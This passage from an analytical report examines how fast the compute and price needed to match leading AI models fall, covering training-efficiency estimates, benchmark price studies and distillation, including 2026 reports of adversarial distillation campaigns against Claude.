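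Scher's own test case supports the commenter. The newer of his two Qwen models needed a tenth of the training compute, but it wrote about seven times as many tokens to complete the index. He estimates that this run cost $38, compared with $3.40 for the older model. A follower with few chips could match a leader's model this way and still struggle to serve as many customers.

Scher noted that the estimate lacks data on some closed models. OpenAI's o1 may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but OpenAI hasn't published how much compute it used. If o1 were on the frontier, the line would start lower and fall less steeply. The commenter expected missing models to bias the estimate downwards in most cases, presumably because some of the most efficient recent models are missing too.

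### A forecast that the index overtook

Scher and the commenter both made forecasts that could be checked. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Scher predicted that a year later the least training compute used to reach a score of 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold fall. The commenter predicted about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a 13-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. They therefore disagreed less than the argument suggested.

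The forecasts can't be resolved as written, because a score of 65 no longer means the same thing. In January 2026 Artificial Analysis released a new version of the index, on which the best models scored 50 or below, compared with 73 on the old one, VentureBeat reported. On 4 September 2026, weeks before the deadline, the company added two harder tests and dropped a science test that had become too easy. It soon replaced two more. To settle the forecasts, someone would have to run the ten old benchmarks on the small models of 2026 and know how much compute was used to train them.

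Qwen 3.8, the 27-billion-parameter model whose score of 52 Willison reported in August, allows a rough check of the forecasts. The index had changed again in June, but a model at that level would very probably have passed 65 on the old scale. If the model uses all its parameters for every token, 3 × 10^23 FLOP would have been enough to train it on about 1.9 trillion tokens. According to Scher, Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion. With that much data, training Qwen 3.8 would have taken 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above both forecasters' intervals. So this model probably doesn't confirm either forecast. A smaller and weaker one might, since Qwen 3.8 is considerably more capable than the forecasts required.

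### Catching up and moving the frontier

All of Scher's figures describe catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to repeat something that a model has already done. Progress at the frontier, by contrast, is the increase in what the leader can do with its compute because of better methods. To measure it, researchers estimate how much compute an old method would have needed to match today's best model. Nobody has used an old method to train such a model, so they train a series of small models with it, see how performance rises with compute, and extrapolate.

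The compute needed to catch up can fall faster or slower than the compute needed to advance the frontier. Followers can catch up faster by learning from the leader's example and its model's outputs, but this doesn't move the frontier. On the other hand, if returns to extra compute diminish rapidly at the frontier, the leader could need an enormous increase in compute to match a modest improvement in methods. Progress in methods at the frontier would then be equivalent to more compute than the catch-up rate suggests.

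In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) used data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to estimate how much of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, came from training compute, from progress shared by all developers, and from its developer's own methods. Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last periods in the data, or by a factor of about 3.5 per year.

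At the frontier, compute mattered far more than methods. The best model of the last period was trained with nearly 5,000 times as much compute as the best model of the first, and compute explained 88% of its performance, up from 77%. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute.

They found large savings below the frontier. The least compute a major developer used to reach 15% on the exam, adjusted for guessing, fell 50-fold. With smaller developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. If both falls took the 26 months from January 2023 to the end of the data, the annual rates were about 6-fold and 60-fold. The estimates in the dispute over Scher's analysis span much the same range.

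On average, though, small developers got less out of their compute than major ones. The extra factor of 160 must therefore come from a few exceptional models. Some of these may reflect real skill, and others distillation, tuning to the exam or wrong compute figures. A typical follower is unlikely to do as well. Even within one company, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute as a model at the 90th percentile to get the same result.

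These results are compatible, because a leader can owe its position almost entirely to compute while followers repeat its earlier results with a small fraction of the compute it used. But the data end in early 2025, before reinforcement learning took up a large share of training, so compute may explain a different share of performance now.

### Gains that grow with the budget

Efficiency gains also don't help everyone equally. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated. They removed improvements one at a time from a small modern transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements and the move from LSTMs to transformers reduced it by a factor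 of 7.9, although multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7.

The larger gains appeared only as models grew. The main one came from replacing the LSTM with the transformer, whose advantage increases with scale. Developers later found that they had been using too little data for the size of their models, and correcting this also helps more in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated both effects to the compute budgets of 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. The transformer contributed a factor of 352, the better balance of data and model size 3.7, and everything else 2.6. In a training run of only 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be as low as 20-fold, less than hardware improved over a similar period.

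So the old estimate that algorithms improve threefold each year may not reflect a steady flow of new ideas. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical case in which developers switch to transformers in 2018 and then only build larger ones. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold with scale by 2025, the standard method counts this as a tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though nobody has improved the algorithms since the switch.

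Gundlach and colleagues found that the measured rate of progress depends on the architecture used as the baseline. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, in which only part of the model processes each token, gains 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs. They estimate that its advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at twofold. Today's leaders and followers all use transformers, so the gain over LSTMs is little help in predicting how quickly one will catch up with another.

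A follower with a small, fixed budget benefits least from such gains. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research group Forethought, uses an earlier version of the same results. It reports that efficiency doubled about every 7 months when compute grew as it did from 2017 to 2025, but only about every 13 months when compute was held at 10^18 FLOP. Almost all of the gain at fixed compute came from the switch to transformers. Forethought adds that the mixture-of-experts design probably also gains with scale. One study put its advantage at sevenfold for a run of 10^22 FLOP and found that it was still growing.

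A large budget may also help a developer find these methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a way of saving memory that researchers introduced in 2019 and tested mainly on small models. The benefit was hard to see in small models, which have memory to spare, but it became crucial as models grew. A developer that can afford only small experiments might discard such a method, while a leader would see its value.

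The evidence for this is thin at the scale that matters. Ho notes that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate across five orders of magnitude to reach their conclusions about runs of 10^23 FLOP. He also points out that AI capabilities improved a good deal in the year before he wrote, although training compute grew little, and that better data explains this more easily than scale does. Reinforcement learning probably works better on large models, since a model must sometimes succeed at a task before it can learn from its successes, but nobody has measured how that advantage grows.

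Past progress may also have favoured large budgets partly because developers were looking for methods that suit them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that most progress so far has favoured large training runs, but suggests that if compute stopped growing, researchers might develop methods that make ever better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Followers with limited compute also have an incentive to develop such methods.

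### What a follower can get from public methods

The efficiency gains come from better data as well as better algorithms. Patel and Han measured the two separately in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of these recipes and collections, using up to 10^19 FLOP for each model, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The best data reduced the compute needed 12-fold over the period, and the best recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is less than the 44-fold reduction that multiplying the separate gains would give.

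*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a similar rate, based on the cost of matching OpenAI's GPT-2. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later, nanochat, a small public project, matched its performance for $73, a 600-fold reduction. The post attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware and 2.5 to better use of the chips. The remaining factor of 40, attributed to algorithms and data, is equivalent to costs falling by a factor of 1.7 each year. The total reduction is documented, but the breakdown is a guess by a writer who claims no expertise in training language models.

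These low rates come from very small models, and both cases leave out most of post-training. Patel and Han add that they tested no synthetic data or material written by paid experts, and that some of the methods they included help only in larger models. Their rate is best read as what a developer gains from published recipes and public text on a small budget. Scher's models could also have benefited from everything else, including private data and the outputs of stronger models.

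Later work hasn't narrowed the range much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates, based on 2024 research, that the compute needed falls by a factor of 2 to 6 a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites a factor of 3 to 60. Ho's best guess, with post-training included, is a factor of 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) found that existing estimates still disagreed by an order of magnitude.

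Ho's figure seems the most reasonable for a well-funded follower that can learn from the leader's models. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would match the leader's current capability in about a year, even without cheaper chips or a growing budget. At the rate Patel and Han measured, it would take about five years.

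## Measured falls in the price of running a model at a given capability

Prices for running models are public, whereas estimates of training compute often rest on outsiders' guesses because many developers don't disclose it. Companies sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to a model and receive an answer. They post a price per million tokens. Input tokens, the text the customer sends, usually cost less than output tokens, the text the model writes. The Internet Archive keeps old copies of many price lists. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compiles 21,024 prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, using these and other public records.

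Most studies of these prices track the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark. *Metrics of model ability* (2026), a note from the evaluation group METR, points out that this cost is finite only for a model that can reach the score. The price history of a capability therefore begins when a developer first achieves it, often with an expensive model.

### Why a price is not a cost

A posted price includes a profit margin, which depends on competition. When OpenAI was charging $15 per million input tokens for its reasoning model o1, DeepSeek offered a rival, R1, for $0.55. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, takes this as evidence that o1's price reflected market power, since nobody could profitably sell reasoning for $0.55 if it were inherently expensive. That is plausible, though R1 may also have been cheaper to run, or DeepSeek may have sold it at a loss. Artificial Analysis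 also believes that growing competition helped lower the cost of every level of intelligence in 2025. Shrinking margins can lower prices only until they reach cost, while technical progress can go on for longer.

Large customers often pay less than the posted price. Zhu lists discounts for bulk jobs, for long-term commitments and for text that the provider has already processed. If these discounts have grown, actual prices have fallen faster than posted prices.

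Better chips make an existing model cheaper to run, but sellers rarely pass the savings on to customers. Zhu found that the price of a typical model already on sale fell only 7% a year. The price of a given capability falls mainly when a seller releases a new model that has it at a lower price.

The cost of running a model depends on how many tokens it uses as well as the price of each token. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. By December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could reach that score with about 5 million, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). The whole test cost a third as much with GPT-5.2, even though each token cost around three times as much.

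### Epoch AI's study of token prices

In March 2025 Epoch AI published the most widely cited estimate of these price falls. For each milestone, such as matching GPT-4's score on a science exam, it fitted a trend line to the successive record-low prices of models that reached it, much as Scher later did for training compute. The study covered six benchmarks and weighted input and output prices three to one.

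The price of running a model at a given capability fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the capability milestone, with a median of 50. Running a model at GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024. A fitted line gives a 40-fold fall per year for this milestone, while the two end points alone give about 27-fold.

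The fastest falls all began after January 2024, and Epoch AI was unsure whether they would last. Some are based on very little data. The trend for matching Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, for example, comes from four models released within eight months. The price fell 33-fold in that time, so any yearly rate is extrapolated from less than a year of data.

Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its study because they write so many more tokens that their price per token is misleading. For the other models, it checked six trends against the full cost of running the benchmark and found similar results. Where the two measures differed most, the cost of running the benchmark fell 200-fold a year and the price per token fell 400-fold. But reasoning models soon took over the top of the rankings, and in February 2026 Epoch AI described the study as less than ideal evidence, because it had ignored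 those models and was probably unusually exposed to developers tuning their models to the tests.

### The cost of a whole benchmark

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, included reasoning models by calculating what it cost to run an entire benchmark. They took Epoch AI's records of how many tokens each model had used and multiplied them by the lowest price on offer, which they found in archived pages from Artificial Analysis. The prices run from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted the equation

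log(cost of the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

Here t is time, and logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. β₂ is the change in log cost per unit of time at a fixed score. With natural logarithms and t in years, the cost falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year.

The main sample includes a model only if no earlier model was both cheaper to run and higher-scoring. The table gives the yearly fall in price for this sample, with 90% confidence intervals. OTIS Mock AIME is a set of competition mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software bugs.

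| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models only | Open-weight models, after removing cheaper hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6× (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.2× (1.5 to 6.8) |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7× (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7× (1.9 to 11.3) | 3.3× (1.4 to 7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× (0.7 to 32.2) | too little data | too little data |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the first column as a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. They use open-weight models to separate technical progress from competition. Any company can sell access to one, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. On the mathematics test, prices fell much faster across all models than across open-weight models alone, which suggests that profit margins were shrinking. On the science exam, the two rates were nearly the same.

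They then removed the effect of hardware, assuming that the cost of a given amount of computation falls by 30% a year. They attribute the remaining fall, about threefold a year, to algorithms in a broad sense. The cost of running a model depends mainly on how many of its parameters are active for each token, because the chips have to load and multiply each active parameter. Distillation and mixture-of-experts designs reduce that number. Other methods, such as processing many customers' requests together, reduce the cost per parameter.

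The threefold figure is uncertain in both directions. An earlier analysis by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues put the yearly fall for open-weight models at 3- to 4-fold using a regression, and at about 12-fold by following the cheapest models within bands of similar quality. When *The Price of Progress* includes every open-weight model instead of only the best value ones, the fall on GPQA Diamond is 1.2-fold, and the interval includes a price rise. Hardware may also account for more of the fall, because running a model depends on memory and the links between chips as well as raw operations. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page listed an estimate that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute had grown 2.6-fold.

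Prices fell much faster at high levels of capability than at low ones. For models with the highest scores on GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for those with the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues think developers may have used distillation and mixture-of-experts designs more heavily in the stronger models. Another likely reason is that the first model to reach a new level tends to be large and inefficient, so the first efficient competitor lowers the price sharply, and most of the easy savings have been made by the time the level is several years old.

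Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their estimates are lower than Epoch AI's. They counted the extra tokens that reasoning models generate, their data begin a year later and so miss the earliest price cuts, and they had almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

### Coding tasks

The SWE-bench result is too weak to be very useful. It rests on 13 models, and the interval runs from a rise in cost to a 32-fold fall. Much of the cost came from text that a model had already processed, and Gundlach and colleagues had to apply today's prices for such text to earlier years.

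Prices fell faster on other coding tests. On WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, the cost of reaching a given score halved about every two months from mid-2023 to mid-2025, a 64-fold fall per year. GPT-4 cost about $0.60 per task in June 2023, and two years later the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B matched its score for $0.0014. Different ways of fitting the trend line give halving times of 1.7 to 2.4 months. On Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises, the range is 1.0 to 2.4 months, based on little more than a year of data.

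These figures are costs per task, so Epoch AI's omission of reasoning tokens can't explain why they are so far above the 5- to 10-fold range. The WeirdML calculation applies prices from the summer of 2025 to models released earlier, which makes open-weight models look cheap earlier than they were. That probably exaggerates the speed of the decline somewhat, but is unlikely to account for the whole difference. Costs may have fallen faster for code than for other tasks, or faster in 2023 than later.

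### Measurements from 2026

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI with Luke Emberson, gives the most thorough estimate of the lowest cost of reaching a given score. It covers mathematics, science and games of skill, and compares models, reasoning settings and token limits. Since 2023, the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter on average, or 13-fold a year. According to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), that is four times as fast as costs fell in DNA sequencing and six times as fast as in computing.

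In their best-known example, the price fell much faster than average. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the fall at roughly 725-fold. At the average rate, the price would have fallen less than 50-fold.

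Other estimates are both higher and lower than Roodman's. In its February newsletter, Epoch AI very roughly estimated a 5- to 10-fold fall a year. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, by the consultancy CatalystNeuro, reported a 30-fold fall over the year to August 2026. It used Artificial Analysis's cost per task, which is the cost of running the whole Intelligence Index divided by the number of tasks.

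Zhu estimates a much slower decline. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant quality fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. All of the decline came in 2025. The difference in method explains part of the gap. Zhu's index, of the kind statistical agencies use for computers, averages over all the models on sale, while Roodman looked only for the best deal. But even the prices of the cheapest strong models in Zhu's data fell by only 37% to 57% a year, depending on the cut-off.

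Much of the rest probably comes from the number of tokens used. Roodman measured the cost of finishing a task, which also falls when a model needs fewer tokens, as happened on FrontierMath. Zhu also tried to measure prices per task and could not establish a decline. But the token counts came from a single month and covered only 14 of the 87 models that had set the lowest cost in Roodman's data, so Zhu doesn't treat this as a test of Roodman's result.

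Leaked test questions can distort these price studies as well as Scher's estimate. Six of the ten benchmarks that anchor Zhu's quality scale showed signs of leaks. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but under one method it lowered the estimated yearly price fall from 53% to 30%. Epoch AI adds that small distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than elsewhere and seem more brittle.

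A roughly tenfold fall in price each year is a reasonable estimate for buyers who are willing to switch to the cheapest adequate model and whose tasks resemble the benchmarks. It is probably too high for less familiar work.

### The newest models cost more to run

The leading models became more expensive to use even as reaching a given level of capability got cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best models on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were bigger and reasoned for longer. Across all the models in their data, the cost of a benchmark run stayed flat or rose. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

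When Gundlach and colleagues adjusted for the cost of each run, the yearly improvement on GPQA Diamond shrank by about half, so some of the recent progress came with higher spending per answer. The improvement on the mathematics and software tests shrank by only 15% to 20%, perhaps because reinforcement learning had raised those scores without directly raising running costs. The adjustment made no difference among the seven models that set a new record on GPQA Diamond, but seven models are too few to separate the effect of cost from the effect of time.

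Du finds a similar split in prices per token. They halved every 1.1 years for cheap models and showed almost no trend for flagship models. But Du defines a flagship as a model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens. A model that drops below $5 leaves the category, so the category's prices could hardly have fallen far.

A new capability is therefore expensive at first and becomes cheap later. Epoch AI gives the example of an AI system that can do a complex piece of work for $50,000. If the price fell tenfold each year, the same work would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

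### Whose models lower the price

Who brings the price down matters for a compute lead. Epoch AI's 2025 data contain 21 trends, one for each pairing of a benchmark with a milestone. OpenAI's models set the milestone in 20 of them and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the other. In all 21, the cheapest model at the end of the trend came from a different company. Google made eleven of these models, Microsoft nine and Meta one. So rivals matched earlier results at a tiny fraction of the price, often within a year or two. But these three companies are among the largest owners of AI chips, so their success is little evidence of what a developer with less compute could do.

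The original leader also made some of the largest cuts. Performance matching GPT-4 Turbo on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 cost $15 per million tokens in November 2023. OpenAI lowered that to $0.26 with GPT-4o mini about eight months later, and rivals then lowered it to $0.12. By contrast, OpenAI cut the price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond only from $37.50 to $15, and Mistral, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft made the remaining cuts.

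In Zhu's index, most of the decline came in a few months when new models were released. GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini account for nearly all of the drop in May 2025, and GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini for almost two thirds of the drop in September. All four are small OpenAI models. DeepSeek-R1, the main contribution from a follower, accounts for about a third of the drop in February.

Tabarrok concludes from the price of GPT-5.6 Luna that open models threaten the leaders less than people think, because the leaders' own models are also getting cheaper at every level of performance. Leaders have an advantage in making cheaper models because they can use their largest models to train small ones. When a leader causes the fall in price, customers pay less for the capability, but rivals haven't necessarily learned how to produce it.

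Open-weight models are better evidence about followers, because any company can run them. By November 2025, according to Gundlach and colleagues, they had most of the best scores available at low and medium cost on GPQA Diamond, while proprietary models still had the highest scores overall. The cost of reaching a given score with the best open-weight models fell about 4.6-fold a year, partly because hardware got cheaper. At that rate, in about 18 months a company with a tenth of the leader's budget for running models could serve a given capability to as many users as the leader does now, provided that someone has released an open-weight model with that capability. At Roodman's 13-fold rate, which includes the leaders' own small models, it would take about 11 months.

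## Distillation from leading models: experiments and reported campaigns

Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, probably accounts for part of the fast catch-up progress that Scher and others measured. In 2026, American AI companies and government agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a huge scale. Experiments show how much a model gains from distillation, but most are small. The accusers give figures for the volume of text taken, but none has measured how much it improved the Chinese models.

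### How a student learns from a teacher

In distillation, one model, called the student, trains on the outputs of another, called the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave the technique its name in 2015. In their version, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities.

If the text so far is "They cancelled the match because of", the teacher might give "rain" a 40% probability of coming next, "snow" 30% and "Tuesday" almost nothing. The developer adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the mismatch between the two models, which is usually measured as

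mismatch = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the teacher's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The result is zero only if the two models' probabilities are identical. Ordinary training text would show the student only that the writer chose "rain", but the teacher's probabilities also show that "snow" was nearly as likely, so the student learns more from each word.

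Companies that sell access to a model usually return only the text it writes, so an outsider has to use a cruder method. This method is now also commonly called "distillation", as the RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* explains. The outsider sends the teacher many prompts, stores its answers, and can discard bad ones, such as wrong solutions to mathematics problems. The outsider then trains the student to predict the remaining text token by token, as in pre-training. Each answer is a sample from the teacher's probabilities, so a large enough collection contains much of the information in those probabilities.

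The reasoning a model writes before its answer is especially useful for distillation because the student can learn the steps as well as the result, so some companies hide it. OpenAI's September 2026 statement, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, calls this text "protected reasoning" and warns that it can help others reproduce a model's capabilities.

A teacher model can also grade the student model's work, choose the better of two answers, or create new tasks for the student to train on. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* counts all of these as distillation, which makes it hard to say where the practice ends. For example, a developer might use a GPT model to build a small program that cleans up documents, use that program to produce a large collection of text, and train a new model on the text. Whether the new model is distilled from GPT depends largely on the definition.

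In another variant, the student writes part of an answer and the teacher supplies probabilities for what should follow, so the training addresses mistakes the student actually makes. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* compares this with training on text that the teacher wrote. In its 2026 experiments, students that learned from their own writing scored 1.8 percentage points higher on average, and 3.55 points higher after training on longer texts. But they used more compute, because a student must keep writing new text as it trains. For a fixed amount of compute, stored text from the teacher could be better.

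This variant requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. An outsider can get these from an open-weight model but rarely from a closed one. Nathan Lambert writes the newsletter Interconnects and has helped build the Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory. In *How distillation is used today*, he suggests that open models may be easier to learn from because developers can modify them.

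### What students gained in experiments

Early attempts to copy a leading model by training on its answers were disappointing. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT, using up to 150 million tokens of data. Human raters at first thought the copies were about as good as ChatGPT, but more careful tests showed that the copies had picked up its style and improved little on tasks that the training text hardly covered. The researchers concluded that a developer would gain more from a better base model (the model before this extra training) than from imitation.

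By January 2025 DeepSeek had better base models and far more text. It collected about 800,000 examples, mostly written by its reasoning model R1, and trained several smaller models on them, including four from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the examples at around 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens in total. The table gives the scores that Epoch AI lists. AIME is a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, and MATH is a collection of somewhat easier contest problems.

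| Model | Active parameters | Approximate training compute | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 8 × 10^23 FLOP | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
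| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI estimated R1's compute. The students' figures assume that training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens, and use the 18 trillion tokens that Scher gives for Qwen2.5. Nearly all of the students' compute went into Alibaba's original pre-training. One pass through R1's examples took 1/4,500 as much compute as that pre-training.

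The distillation step therefore took very little compute, but it only worked because someone had already trained a capable base model. The 32B student took almost as much compute as R1 did, if we include what Alibaba used to train the base model. The 7B student took about a fifth as much. It kept 95% of R1's score on MATH, but only about 70% of its scores on the two harder tests. The smallest student's 33.8% on GPQA Diamond is not far above the 25% that guessing would give.

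Epoch AI saw much larger savings in the same results, with several times less pre-training compute needed on GPQA Diamond and multiple orders of magnitude less on MATH. It found that difference suspicious. A likely reason for the difference is that even the smallest student scored 84% on MATH, so the test barely separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI also says the students had access to R1's full probabilities, but this seems to be a slip, since it counts the training data as written examples. If the students saw only text, an outsider with enough of R1's answers could have trained them the same way.

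Distilling from a newer model doesn't guarantee large gains. *The Distillation Game* (2026) used Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, as the student and trained it on reasoning written by GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the student scored 3% after training on questions and answers alone, and between 52% and 55% after training on the reasoning. On the harder MATH problems, the same change raised its score only from 11% to between 12% and 16%. The student had scored below 1% on GSM8K before any training, so part of the gain there probably came from learning how to set out an answer. Summaries of the reasoning also helped, though less than the full text, so a company that shows its customers only summaries makes distillation less effective but doesn't prevent it.

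Distillation sometimes fails because the student model is too small. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), the teacher was a procedure that called a model between 3 and 85 times for each problem. The student, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, was trained to do the same work by itself. More calls nearly always improved the teacher's results, but the student's results showed no clear trend. Changing the mix of training data, training for longer and adjusting more of the student's parameters all failed to close the gap, but a student with 4 billion parameters did better than the teacher. If this holds for larger models, a follower can't always train a small, cheap model to match what a leader achieves with a lot of inference compute.

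A better teacher can even produce a worse student. In *Open models recap*, a July 2026 episode of his podcast, Lambert said that the best public collection of reasoning examples still came from QwQ-32B, an old model by then. Many people had tried to make a better collection with a stronger teacher, he said, but had failed. He didn't know whether even training on Claude's hidden reasoning would make an Olmo model smarter. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) includes a smaller example, in which two teachers were about equally accurate but the one that wrote shorter answers produced the weaker student.

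The same paper suggests that distillation can make reinforcement learning cheaper. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning with guidance from an 8-billion-parameter teacher. Consulting the teacher added slightly to the computation in each update. But the student soon learned the teacher's more concise reasoning, so after an early stage each training step took less time than in ordinary reinforcement learning.

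In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), researchers at Apple found that distillation beats ordinary training if the teacher already exists or will serve several students, but only up to a compute budget that rises with the size of the student. If a developer has to train the teacher first and wants only one student, ordinary training is usually better. A follower that copies a leader benefits from distillation because the leader has already trained the teacher. But for a student of a given size, that benefit disappears once the follower's compute budget is large enough.

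### How much of a compute lead distillation removes

Epoch AI tried to estimate how much distillation saves across a broad range of abilities, which matters more to a would-be rival than the saving on a single test, but had little evidence. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on multiple benchmarks after training on six times fewer tokens. Ai2 also used other methods, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound on distillation's contribution. OpenAI's "mini" models, distilled from its larger ones, probably have several times fewer parameters. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do clearly worse on some benchmarks, particularly those that test factual knowledge.

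Epoch AI tentatively concluded from this that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, and by much more if the follower wants only a few narrow skills. One of the examples is measured in tokens and the other in parameters, and neither converts neatly into compute. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities.

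If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and distillation cuts the compute the follower needs by a factor of four, the effective gap shrinks from tenfold to 2.5-fold. With a G of 4.2 in the lag formula, the lag falls from 19 months to about 8. The higher values of G would be wrong here because they come from data on models that had probably already benefited from distillation, so using them would count its effect twice.

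Even eight months may be too optimistic. The follower can't start collecting answers until the leader's model is available. Training a new model then takes perhaps three months, according to Epoch AI, and the leader continues to advance in the meantime. Distillation alone won't put the follower in front, but Epoch AI notes that a follower that has caught up cheaply is better placed to overtake the leader by other means.

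The leader can also distil its own models into cheaper ones, with full access to their output probabilities, but it has no stronger model to distil its best one from. Distillation therefore helps the follower more at the frontier. Epoch AI thinks distillation is the most promising way for a developer with little compute to keep up, but doubts it can make up for a tenfold compute gap.

As in the price studies, benchmarks probably overstate the abilities of distilled models, because a developer can collect answers to the kinds of questions that popular tests contain. Leaders may also withhold their strongest models, which would leave followers with weaker models to distill from.

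### The campaigns that companies and agencies reported

Distillation is an ordinary part of AI development. Nvidia's recent Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight models, according to *The distillation panic*, and Ai2's Olmo models from a mixture of open and closed ones. When a lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled technology from OpenAI, he answered, "Partly." Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic generally forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models, but have seldom enforced the rule. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation, and the accusations of 2026 concern the adversarial kind.

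The first detailed accusation came on 23 February 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese developers had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The developers had concentrated on reasoning, coding and tool use. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

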